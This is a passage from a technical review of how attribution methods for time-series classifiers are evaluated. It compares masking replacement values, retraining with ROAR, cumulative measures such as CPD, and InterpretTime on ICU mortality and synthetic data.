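Suppose the laboratory reported three lactate results for a patient and the program copied each one forward, so that lactate is 1 for the first five hours, 5 for the next twelve and 2 for the remaining 31. Across all patients, lactate averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows four ways to mask the value at hour 10.

| Replacement | Lactate at hour 10 | Rescaled value | Size of the change |
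|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.5 | – |
| Zero | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Patient's average over time | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Previous reading | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Value redrawn from another patient | for example 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.9 |

Replacing the lactate reading with zero makes it look normal, because zero represents the average patient in rescaled data. Using the patient's own average has nearly the same effect here, but it would change little if the lactate had been high for the whole stay. Using the previous value changes nothing, because hour 9 holds a copy of the same result.

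Redrawing masked values works best when researchers know the correct distribution to draw from, as Ismail and colleagues did for their synthetic data. For a real patient, nobody knows the distribution of lactate given everything else in the record.

Researchers who work with other kinds of time series often try several fillers. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes an early study with four of them, including zero and the mean, and a later one that averages over several fillers and masks series in chunks. Averaging makes a result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it hides cases where the fillers disagree.

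On the hospital data, Enguehard masked the same 20% of cells with each patient's average and then with zeros. The table gives the cross-entropy and the share of predictions that masking reversed, which is one minus the accuracy measure.

| Method | Reversed: average | Reversed: zero | Cross-entropy: average | Cross-entropy: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 1.2% | 2.9% | 0.095 | 0.122 |
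| Augmented occlusion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| LIME | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Dynamask | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Extrmask | 1.9% | 5.7% | 0.118 | 0.318 |

Replacing masked values with zeros reverses at least twice as many predictions as replacing them with averages over time, for every method. Zeros also produce larger differences between methods. Extrmask leads the next-best method on cross-entropy by 0.020 with averages and by 0.190 with zeros. Dynamask ties with DeepLIFT with averages, which resemble the replacements used in Dynamask's training, but falls behind with zeros.

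These tables include no random ranking, so they do not show how many predictions would change if a random fifth of the record were set to zero. Zheng and colleagues do include one, on five datasets from outside intensive care. They masked the top 10% of cells and report the model's remaining performance, so a lower number means masking did more damage. Each entry below gives the result of replacing masked cells with the feature's mean, then with zero.

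| Ranking | PAM (movement sensors) | Epilepsy (brain recordings) | Boiler (valve faults) | Wafer (chip production) | Freezer (power use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.979 / 0.979 | 0.939 / 0.940 | 0.814 / 0.895 | 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.772 / 0.775 |
| Dynamask | 0.778 / 0.777 | 0.816 / 0.361 | 0.808 / 0.555 | 0.488 / 0.488 | 0.452 / 0.355 |
| TimeX | 0.749 / 0.754 | 0.852 / 0.454 | 0.563 / 0.416 | 0.463 / 0.465 | 0.469 / 0.465 |
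| TimeX++ | 0.717 / 0.775 | 0.845 / 0.355 | 0.385 / 0.361 | 0.410 / 0.400 | 0.379 / 0.377 |

On the boiler data, Dynamask looks no better than a random ranking when masked values are replaced with means (0.808 against 0.814), but much better when they are replaced with zeros (0.555 against 0.895). On the epilepsy data, changing the replacement value cuts Dynamask's score by more than half but leaves the random ranking's score about the same. The best method depends on the replacement value on three of the five datasets, although some of the differences between methods are well within the reported variation.

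### Masking the copies as well

Masking a single hour removes little information when copies of the reading remain in other hours. If a zero replaces the lactate at hour 10, the model still receives a value of 5 at eleven other hours. The three masking strategies that Leung and colleagues compared therefore also mask hours after the selected reading, and fill all the masked hours with the value that came just before it. The strategies are END (mask until the record ends), STD (stop once the real value has moved more than one standard deviation) and STD-BAL (apply STD to readings in ranked order until the mask covers a fixed number of cells).

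Suppose an attribution selects the patient's lactate at hour 6, the first hour with a value of 5. END replaces hours 6 to 48 with the earlier value of 1, masking 43 cells. STD stops at hour 18, where the lactate drops to 2, so it masks 12 cells. STD-BAL masks the same 12, then continues to the next reading in the ranking if it has not reached its limit.

The number of cells masked under END can vary widely. With 28 features, fifty selected readings can cover as few as 50 cells if they all lie in the last two hours, but they cover at least 1,316 of the 1,344 cells if they include every feature at hour 2. Leung and colleagues plot the counts and find that END tends to mask the most cells. Integrated gradients mainly masks recent hours under all three strategies, while the cells masked for augmented occlusion, Dynamask and WinIT are spread more evenly over the stay.

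WinIT's scores show how much the strategy matters.

| WinIT on MIMIC-III | END | STD |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUROC, top 5% of readings | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| Drop in AUROC, top 50 readings per patient | 0.099 | 0.076 |
| Change in prediction, top 5% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Change in prediction, top 50 | 0.079 | 0.070 |

Changing the masking strategy lowered the AUROC drop by 0.020 to 0.023. The changes Leung and colleagues made to WinIT itself had smaller effects. Under STD, taking the maximum over the window of predictions instead of the mean lowered the drop by 0.012 to 0.013, and measuring the change in the prediction with a different formula lowered it by at most 0.004. Someone comparing two methods from papers that used different masking strategies could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

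Leung and colleagues warn that the fixed number in STD-BAL introduces its own bias, because it removes a smaller share of information that is spread over many hours. They recommend reporting several strategies together.

All three strategies have trouble with copied laboratory results, because they fill the gap with the previous value. If an attribution selects the lactate at hour 10 instead of hour 6, STD fills hours 10 to 17 with the 5 from hour 9, which leaves the record unchanged. END would extend the 5 to the end of the stay, making a recovering patient look sick. Masking works as intended only when the attribution selects the first hour of a new result. This favours FIT, which scores the arrival of new information, and especially WinIT, which compares removing a feature from one hour onwards with removing it from the next hour onwards. An attribution that gives all twelve copies equal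 credit may be just as faithful, but it would waste most of its selections on later copies.

### Retraining after removal

Whatever values replace the masked cells, the record may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The change in the output then reflects both the loss of the information in those cells and the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed with photographs how large this reaction can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images.

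Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It calculates an attribution for every example in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked fraction of each example's features with a fixed value, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than random rankings on three image datasets.

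Hooker and colleagues raise the objection that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds up, the removed inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may contain the same information. In intensive care, a network retrained without high lactate values could learn to rely on blood pressure instead. ROAR would then show almost no drop in accuracy, even if the original network had used lactate for every prediction.

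Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other twelve first. Without retraining, masking these twelve quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be masked. Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as an error of the test. But all 16 features also contain a shared random component much larger than the signal, and the best linear model uses the twelve features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The test without retraining is therefore correct that the model depends on the twelve features, and ROAR is also correct that a new model could predict the label without them.

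Retraining creates a further problem if the positions of the masked cells reveal the class. Suppose an attribution highlights lactate mostly in patients for whom the model predicts death. After removal, these patients have filler in the lactate column and the others do not. A network retrained on this data can learn that filler predicts death, so its accuracy stays high and a good attribution looks poor.

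In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) applied ROAR to hospital mortality prediction, using 43,005 intensive-care stays from the newer MIMIC-IV database. Each record covers 24 hours and 164 features. ArchDetect, which comes from research on interactions between features, ranked first on every model they tried. Their records contain even more copied values than the usual MIMIC-III grid because they filled gaps backwards as well as forwards, so a result can appear in hours before the laboratory reported it. Under ROAR, a retrained model can still use any copy that the attribution did not select. The ranking therefore depends more on how well a method locates information that is hard to replace than on how well it identifies the cells the original model used.

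### Extrmask and the zeros in its training

Extrmask gains more from the switch to zeros than any other method in Enguehard's table, possibly because its training closely resembles the sufficiency test with zeros. In training, a penalty pulls its learned replacements towards zero, so the method searches for cells that preserve the prediction when values close to zero fill the rest. The test keeps the top cells, replaces all the others with zeros and compares the predictions. ContraLSP has a similar penalty on its replacements.

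Enguehard's experiment with the strength of this penalty, λ₂, is consistent with such an advantage. He tested each setting by replacing the top 20% of cells with zeros. With the penalty on kept cells fixed at 1, raising λ₂ from 0.1 to 10 increased the cross-entropy from 0.166 to 0.372 and the share of reversed predictions from 3.9% to 6.0%. Enguehard's explanation is that a strong penalty stops the network from putting useful information into the replacements, but the results would also fit another explanation, that a strong penalty makes the training more like the test.

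His comparison of learned replacements with plain zeros is also relevant here. The results mentioned earlier were for the test with patients' averages, and the table adds those for the test with zeros. It shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Replacement during training | Test with patient's average | Test with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.36 ± 0.1 | 9.6 ± 1.3 |
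| Learned, using past hours only | 1.76 ± 0.1 | 12.2 ± 0.8 |
| Learned, using past and future hours | 1.53 ± 0.4 | 10.9 ± 2.3 |

In both tests, Extrmask did about as well with zeros as the training filler as it did in Enguehard's main version, which learns replacements from past and future hours. Learned replacements therefore seem to explain little of Extrmask's lead. Matching the test's filler does not seem to explain the whole lead either, because the version whose training filler matched the test exactly did not come first. All three versions also beat the older methods when the test used averages.

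However, all three were trained with zeros or with values that a penalty pulled towards zero, so the comparison cannot show how much they gained over methods trained with other replacement values. A test with values redrawn from other patients would help settle this, since none of these masks was fitted that way.

A method can use the same zero baseline as the test and still score poorly. Integrated gradients also compares every cell with a record of zeros, yet its comprehensiveness in Enguehard's zero test was 0.01 percentage points. Jang and colleagues argue that the low score comes from how the test adds up the effects of the masked cells.

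### When two large effects cancel

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.60 probability of death, and four cells contribute +0.30, −0.28, +0.05 and +0.04 to it. Removing a cell takes away its contribution. A correct ranking by size puts +0.30 and −0.28 first, while a poor one starts with +0.05 and +0.04.

| Cells removed, in order | Probability of death | Overall change | Sum of the changes at each step |
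|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30, then −0.28 | 0.60 → 0.30 → 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| +0.05, then +0.04 | 0.60 → 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The older measures compare only the first and last probabilities, so the poor ranking scores higher, 0.09 to 0.02. The two most important cells push the probability in opposite directions, so removing both at once hides their influence. Adding up the changes at each step gives the better ranking the higher score.

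For the same reason, a mask trained for preservation can miss the most influential cells. Suppose each cell kept adds 0.02 to the loss, and the rest of the loss is the absolute change in the output. Keeping all four cells gives a loss of 0.08. Hiding the two largest gives the lowest possible loss, 0.06, made up of 0.04 for the two cells kept and 0.02 for the change in the output. The best mask therefore marks +0.30 and −0.28 as unimportant and highlights the two smallest contributions. Those two cells are enough to keep the prediction near 0.60, but a doctor would not learn that one reading had raised the risk by 30 percentage points and another had lowered it by 28.

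Jang and colleagues proposed two measures that add up the steps. Let *x*ₖ be the record after removing the *k* cells with the largest absolute scores. The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

CPD = |*F*(*x*₀) − *F*(*x*₁)| + |*F*(*x*₁) − *F*(*x*₂)| + … + |*F*(*x*ₖ₋₁) − *F*(*x*ₖ)|

where each term adds the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. With two classes, every change counts twice, so the correct ranking in the example has a CPD of 1.16 and the poor one 0.18. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum when the program removes the lowest-ranked cells first, and a lower value is better. The correct ranking has a CPP of 0.18 over two cells.

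### Integrated gradients with and without signs

Jang and colleagues first checked whether cancellation affects the hospital test in practice. They masked 10% of each record with zeros and also calculated the CPD of the first 50 cells.

| Ranking | Predictions reversed | CPD, 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 7.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 1.9% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.9% | 0.027 |
| TIMING | 2.5% | 0.366 |
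| Integrated gradients, sorted by size | 2.6% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, sorted with signs | 14.5% | 0.248 |

Sorting cells by their signed importance scores puts those that support the prediction first, so their effects add up when the program removes them together. Removing the cells that integrated gradients ranks highest then reverses twice as many predictions as removing those that Extrmask ranks highest. Jang and colleagues regard this as proof that the older measures are flawed, since simply changing the order produces a record score.

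One can also read the result more favourably to the older test. Reversing a prediction requires removing the evidence for it, and identifying that evidence requires the signs of the scores as well as their sizes. On this reading, the test measures something reasonable, and earlier studies put integrated gradients at a disadvantage if they discarded its signs. On either reading, the poor results of integrated gradients in the older comparisons are weak evidence against it. This conclusion doesn't depend on accepting CPD, because integrated gradients beats Extrmask on both measures in this table when its scores are sorted with their signs.

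### The full comparison on MIMIC-III

The main comparison covers fourteen methods on the usual one-layer GRU network, with zeros replacing the masked values. The last four columns come from masking 20% of the record at once. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are in percentage points.

| Method | CPD, 50 cells | CPD, 100 cells | Reversed | Cross-entropy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
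| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 2.5% | 0.136 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 2.6% | 0.132 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.327 | 0.447 | 2.5% | 0.136 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.281 | 6.8% | 0.485 | −8.43 | 23.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.189 | 2.6% | 0.374 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.120 | 0.177 | 2.5% | 0.121 | 1.48 | −0.70 |
| LIME | 0.071 | 0.087 | 1.2% | 0.103 | −1.88 | −0.26 |
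| TimeX | 0.064 | 0.101 | 2.6% | 0.117 | 3.81 | −1.70 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.079 | 2.6% | 0.131 | 0.08 | 1.63 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.051 | 1.3% | 0.095 | 1.89 | −0.94 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.038 | 1.1% | 0.106 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.9% | 0.101 | 1.62 | −0.26 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.9% | 0.103 | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 7.9% | 0.301 | −7.11 | 12.69 |

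Extrmask and ContraLSP are the top two methods on reversals, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Extrmask also leads on cross-entropy. DeepLIFT's cross-entropy of 0.374 looks odd, since methods that reversed the same share of predictions scored around 0.13. The ranking is very different on CPD, where TIMING, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP lead and ContraLSP comes last.

The CPD values are small in absolute terms. TIMING's 0.366 adds the changes in both classes' probabilities, so the probability of death moved by a total of 0.183 while the program removed 50 cells, an average of less than 0.004 per cell. For ContraLSP, the total was below 0.007.

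Signed scores alone do not explain the new order, because DeepLIFT and LIME also produce them but rank below Extrmask, whose scores are unsigned. Results on the older measures also differ between studies. With zeros as replacement values, Liu and colleagues found higher comprehensiveness for ContraLSP than for Extrmask (17.4 against 10.9 percentage points), while Jang and colleagues found the opposite (12.7 against 23.4).

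Jang and colleagues also plotted CPP, masking all missing entries and a random 10% of the observed ones, and repeated this with 20% and 40%. Cells that Extrmask and ContraLSP rated unimportant could affect the predictions substantially. Jang and colleagues conclude that these masks tend to give zero importance to cells that count against the predicted class. The four-cell example suggests that a preservation mask may also discard cells that support that class when something else offsets them.

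The pattern extends to two other kinds of network, a transformer and a convolutional network (CNN).

| Method | Transformer: CPD, 100 cells | Transformer: reversed | CNN: CPD, 100 cells | CNN: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.140 | 2.6% | 1.826 | 12.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.129 | 2.6% | 1.349 | 9.5% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.126 | 2.6% | 1.237 | 9.7% |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.091 | 2.5% | 0.424 | 9.1% |
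| Extrmask | 0.081 | 2.7% | 0.633 | 10.4% |
| TimeX | 0.070 | 2.6% | 0.396 | 8.3% |
| TimeX++ | 0.040 | 2.4% | 0.496 | 8.6% |
| ContraLSP | 0.024 | 4.5% | 0.313 | 41.7% |

On the CNN, masking the cells that ContraLSP selected reversed 41.7% of predictions, more than three times as many as masking TIMING's did, but ContraLSP's CPD was only about a sixth of TIMING's. An attribution that can reverse this many predictions would be hard to dismiss. CPD does not capture most of this effect, partly because it stops after 100 cells, while the reversals come from masking about 307.

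### Ties, order and fillers in CPD

ContraLSP's low CPD may also come from ties. CPD requires a ranking of cells, but ContraLSP's gates tend towards fully open or fully closed, so hundreds of cells can share the top score and the first 50 are an arbitrary sample of them. On the GRU network, masking ContraLSP's top 10% of cells reversed 1.9% of predictions, while masking the top 20% reversed 7.9%. This fits a group of cells whose effect appears only when most of them are masked.

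The order of removal can change CPD even when the selected cells stay the same. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative cells can inflate CPD, and that signed methods should not use their signs to set the order. If contributions simply added up, as in the four-cell example, CPD would be the same in any order. But probabilities change less near 0 and 1 than near 0.5, so a cell's effect can depend on when it is removed.

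Suppose a model adds up four cells worth +2, +2, −2 and −2 and converts the total *v* into the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). The total is 0, so the probability starts at 0.5.

| Order of removal | Probability after each step | Sum of changes | CPD with both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.12, 0.50 | 1.52 | 3.05 |

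The alternating order scores 58% higher, although both orders remove the same four cells and all four have the same absolute score. A method could be designed to exploit this, or it could benefit by accident if its scores alternate in sign when sorted by size.

Another drawback of adding up every step is that CPD can count artefacts of masking as evidence of importance. If removing one hour of blood pressure creates an unnatural jump and removing the neighbouring hour smooths it out, CPD includes both changes in the prediction, while a comparison of the first and last predictions would let them cancel. CPD therefore captures real effects that offset each other but may also accumulate false ones, which matters most for models that react strongly to sudden changes. A random ranking would have shown how much CPD such disturbances produce by themselves, but Jang and colleagues did not include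 one in their hospital tables.

The filler also still matters. Jang and colleagues calculated CPD for 10% of the cells, with the patient's average and with zeros.

| Method | CPD with average | CPD with zero |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.250 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 |
| Extrmask | 0.154 | 0.305 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 |
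| TimeX++ | 0.017 | 0.074 |

TIMING performs best when masked values are replaced with zeros, but only ties with GradientSHAP when they are replaced with the patient's average. TIMING and integrated gradients both use a zero baseline, so a test with zeros favors them, as it may also favor Extrmask. Switching from zeros to averages lowers CPD by 58% for TIMING, 56% for integrated gradients, and 50% for Extrmask. The three leading methods stay well ahead of the mask-based methods with either replacement.

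TIMING's advantage over ordinary integrated gradients is much less certain. With 50 cells masked, its CPD is 0.177 against 0.172 when averages replace the masked values, and 0.366 against 0.342 when zeros do. The standard errors are 0.011 and 0.021, although a comparison within each of the five repetitions might show a more consistent difference. Jang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of segment number and length on this task, and TIMING's default had the highest CPD with zeros. The lowest was 0.345, almost the same as ordinary integrated gradients.

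## Studies that set the measures against each other

When researchers score the same attributions with several measures, the best-scoring method often depends on the measure. Ismail and colleagues found that methods whose masking caused the largest drops in accuracy often had the lowest precision. Later studies traced such conflicts to networks that use cells outside the planted signal, replacement values that resemble one of the classes, and measures that give high scores for different properties.

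### Patterns that differ only in height or length

Baer and colleagues built eight synthetic datasets to compare masking scores with known answers. Each series has a single feature and 150 time steps of random noise, with a pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. Both classes contain the same pattern, but in four datasets it is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, which classified at least 90% of test series correctly, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights (72%).

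They then explained 300 test series per dataset with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and scored each attribution in two ways. The masking score, called the degradation score (DS), comes from masking the series twice, once from the highest-ranked step down and once from the lowest-ranked step up:

DS = average of (probability with lowest-ranked steps masked − probability with highest-ranked steps masked)

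If the predicted class's probability is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 after masking one, two and three low-ranked steps, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 after masking the same numbers of high-ranked steps, the gaps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. DS is the mean of these gaps, 0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1. Baer and colleagues masked a number of steps equal to the pattern's length, replacing them with zeros in one version and random noise in the other.

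The second score, AUC-PR′, adjusts AUPRC for the share of planted steps:

AUC-PR′ = (AUPRC − share) / (1 − share)

On the rescaled measure, a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An AUPRC of 0.55 becomes 0.44 when the pattern covers 30 steps and 0.25 when it covers 60, because a random ranking gets a higher AUPRC when more steps belong to the pattern.

Averaged over networks and methods, AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1, the class with the higher or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets, while DS was higher for class 0 in six. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. These values are low even considering that series of the same class in a dataset differ only in their noise and the position of the pattern, which made a strong correlation unlikely.

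The averages hide a large difference between the networks. The table gives results for occlusion, with zeros as the replacement in the masking test.

| Dataset and network | AUC-PR′: class 0 | AUC-PR′: class 1 | DS: class 0 | DS: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves of different heights, ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| Sine waves of different lengths, ResNet | 0.304 | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.019 |
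| Sine waves of different heights, InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| Pulses of different lengths, InceptionTime | 0.226 | 0.555 | 0.105 | 0.540 |

On ResNet, the two scores are higher for opposite classes. On InceptionTime, this version of DS is higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, much like AUC-PR′. Whether masking results conflict with the planted answers therefore depends on what each network learned.

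Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions for a level shift mark the points where the level changes, and so overlap little with the whole window. More generally, a network may legitimately use a few sparse markers, or patterns the researchers did not design.

The answer key may also be incomplete. A 30-step wave differs from a 60-step wave only in what surrounds it, so a faithful attribution for the short wave might highlight the noise next to it, but the key counts those steps as errors.

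Standardisation could cause a further problem. Baer and colleagues appear to have rescaled each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A level shift of height 2 raises the mean of the original series by 0.4 if it lasts 30 steps, as in class 0, and by 0.8 if it lasts 60, as in class 1. After rescaling, the background averages about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, so every background step carries some information about the class. This might be why attributions for the longer level shift did little better than chance on AUC-PR′.

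*xaitimesynth*, the Python package that Baer released in 2026, comes with a warning that a network may take such shortcuts by exploiting differences in the series' overall statistics instead of the planted pattern. The package adds a pattern to a background signal, as in the 2025 study, and records its position automatically. It also offers several measures of how well an attribution locates the pattern, and these can disagree. In the small grid from the rare-time tests, lactate and blood pressure at hour 2 were informative and had 40 and 10 of the 100 points, while sodium had 30. "Relevance mass accuracy", the share of all points on informative cells, is 0.5. "Relevance rank accuracy", the share of the top two cells that are informative, is also 0.5. The attribution passes the "pointing game", which checks only whether the top cell is informative.

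### A good average with one class near zero

Baer's group had first noticed the class differences on real data. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* covers four public datasets, the same two networks and five attribution methods. It compares six replacement strategies and a range of constants from −2 to 2, using 300 test series per class. To make the differences visible, the study subtracts a penalty from the average DS. With two classes and the penalty at full strength, the adjusted score is

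(DS₀ + DS₁) / 2 − |DS₀ − DS₁| / 2

When the two classes are equally large, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. On the FordA dataset, occlusion on InceptionTime with zeros had an average DS of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about 0. On FordB, the average was 0.103 and the adjusted score was 0.015.

The proposed explanation is that a network can associate a replacement value with one class. Masking important steps with that value then strengthens a prediction of that class, even if the attribution is correct. On FordA and FordB, a constant of 0.5 often gave better adjusted scores than zero did, which fits this explanation. Zeros may likewise favour predictions of survival in the mortality test.

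A DS near zero for one class can also be correct. If a network recognises a healthy engine by the absence of any fault, no small group of time steps supports that prediction, and masking any such group should have little effect. Reporting the classes separately, as this study recommends, at least shows readers which predictions an average covers.

### Location against CPD on Switch-Feature

Jang and colleagues scored the same attributions on Switch-Feature by location and by CPD, which removes the top-ranked cells one at a time and adds up the changes in the prediction. The table gives most of their results, with CPD calculated by removing 10% of the cells.

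| Method | CPD | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.949 | 0.391 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.191 | 0.902 | 0.374 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| FIT | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.437 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

TIMING scores best on CPD, Extrmask on AUP and ContraLSP on AUR, but FIT and Dynamask are the weakest methods on both CPD and AUP. Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation with CPD is about 0.29 for AUP and −0.55 for AUR. As in the rare-time test, AUR penalises graded scores even when the ranking is right. Extrmask leads TIMING by much less on AUP (0.978 to 0.926) than on AUR.

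Because the network may not use the planted cells, Jang and colleagues conclude that ContraLSP and Extrmask recover the planted map but explain the model less well as a result. The planted map is probably incomplete here, because the network has to infer the hidden state from all three features. An attribution that credits cells outside the map may score lower on precision and higher on CPD.

CPD may also reward ranking the largest relevant values first, as well as locating the relevant cells. A Switch-Feature record has 300 cells, 100 of them relevant, but CPD for 10% of the record covers only 30. The relevant values average about 0.87 in size, and the largest 30% of them average about 1.25. If removing a cell changes the prediction in proportion to its size, 30 relevant cells picked at random would yield about 70% of the CPD of the 30 largest. ContraLSP's CPD is 76% of TIMING's. Because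 ContraLSP's highest scores are mostly tied, it could have located every relevant cell and still had a lower CPD than TIMING.

Jang and colleagues do not report the CPD of the answer key itself, which would help to decide between these readings. The test would be to rank the planted cells by size, remove the first 30 and compare the resulting CPD with TIMING's 0.208. A much lower value would suggest that the network relies on cells outside the key, while a similar or higher one would suggest that ContraLSP scored below TIMING because of how it ordered the cells.

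### InterpretTime and AUC difference

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) tried to remove one source of bias before scoring. Their method, InterpretTime, trains the network on series that already contain noise in random blocks of up to seven steps, covering between 0 and 80% of each series. The test later masks cells with the same kind of noise, so the masked series resemble the training data. Unlike ROAR, InterpretTime does not retrain the network after masking, so the explanations being tested are of the original network.

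InterpretTime ranks only the cells with positive scores, those that support the prediction. It masks 5% of them, then 15%, and so on up to all of them, and measures the relative fall in the predicted class's probability, (*S* − *S*masked) / *S*. The main measure, AUCtop, is the area under this fall, plotted against the share of the whole record masked. A second measure also uses AUCbottom, the same kind of area with the lowest positive scores masked first:

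F1 = AUCtop × (1 − AUCbottom) / (AUCtop + 1 − AUCbottom)

The table gives AUCtop for networks that recognise a heart-conduction disorder from ECGs.

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
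| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Including a random ranking in the table shows that Kernel SHAP does no better than chance on two of the three networks. AUCtop and F1 mostly put the methods in the same order, but on convolutional networks F1 ranks DeepSHAP above Shapley value sampling on all three datasets, while AUCtop does so only on the ECGs.

Turbé and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset, but did not score attributions against its planted signal. The network's task is to classify whether the frequencies of two sine waves, each 100 steps long, add up to more than a threshold. It could do this from part of each wave, so they did not count the other steps as missed by the attributions.

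Results from a network trained with noise apply only to networks trained that way, so a hospital that wants to explain its existing model would have to replace it first.

AUC difference instead ranks cells by absolute score, ignoring sign, and takes its replacement values from the average series of the "opposite" class. This is the class whose average series gets the lowest predicted-class probability from the model. Deletion starts from the real series and swaps in opposite-class values, beginning with the highest-ranked cells. Insertion starts from the opposite-class average and restores the real values in the same order. The measure is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and its ideal value is 1.

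In the earlier example with contributions of +0.30, −0.28, +0.05 and +0.04, AUC difference would replace the −0.28 cell second, while InterpretTime would never mask it. In a mortality test, AUC difference would compare a predicted survivor with the average patient who died, whereas a test that masks with zeros treats an average reading as neutral for everyone.

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, applied both measures to the same SHAP attributions. They used five datasets, four classifiers, eight ways of dividing a series into segments, and two backgrounds (zeros or the average training series) that SHAP uses to fill in missing values. For most combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segments nor the background made much difference, so the measures had little to disagree about.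 The two InterpretTime measures agreed with each other in every case they analysed, but conflicted with AUC difference in three:

- On GunPoint, which records hand movements, AUC difference favoured the average background and InterpretTime favoured zeros. The classifier was MiniRocket, which summarises a series with many small filters.
- On MilitaryPress, which records an exercise, AUC difference again favoured the average background for MiniRocket. InterpretTime agreed with two kinds of replacement value and disagreed with two others.
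- On KeplerLightCurves, which records the brightness of stars, AUC difference found little difference between the backgrounds for a ResNet. InterpretTime favoured zeros with one replacement value, the average background with another, and neither with the remaining two.

When Papadeas and colleagues used InterpretTime to mask more and more of each GunPoint series with the average background, the classifier's accuracy dipped and then rose again. Such a curve can't be interpreted with a measure that assumes a steady decline. They had left out InterpretTime's training with noise because it made some of their classifiers less accurate, and they suspect that the method is unreliable without it. These conflicts are therefore stronger evidence against the shortened version than against Turbé and colleagues' original. The same problem may affect the mortality tests, because the networks masked there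 were also trained without such noise, as far as the papers describe.

### Three criteria, three winners

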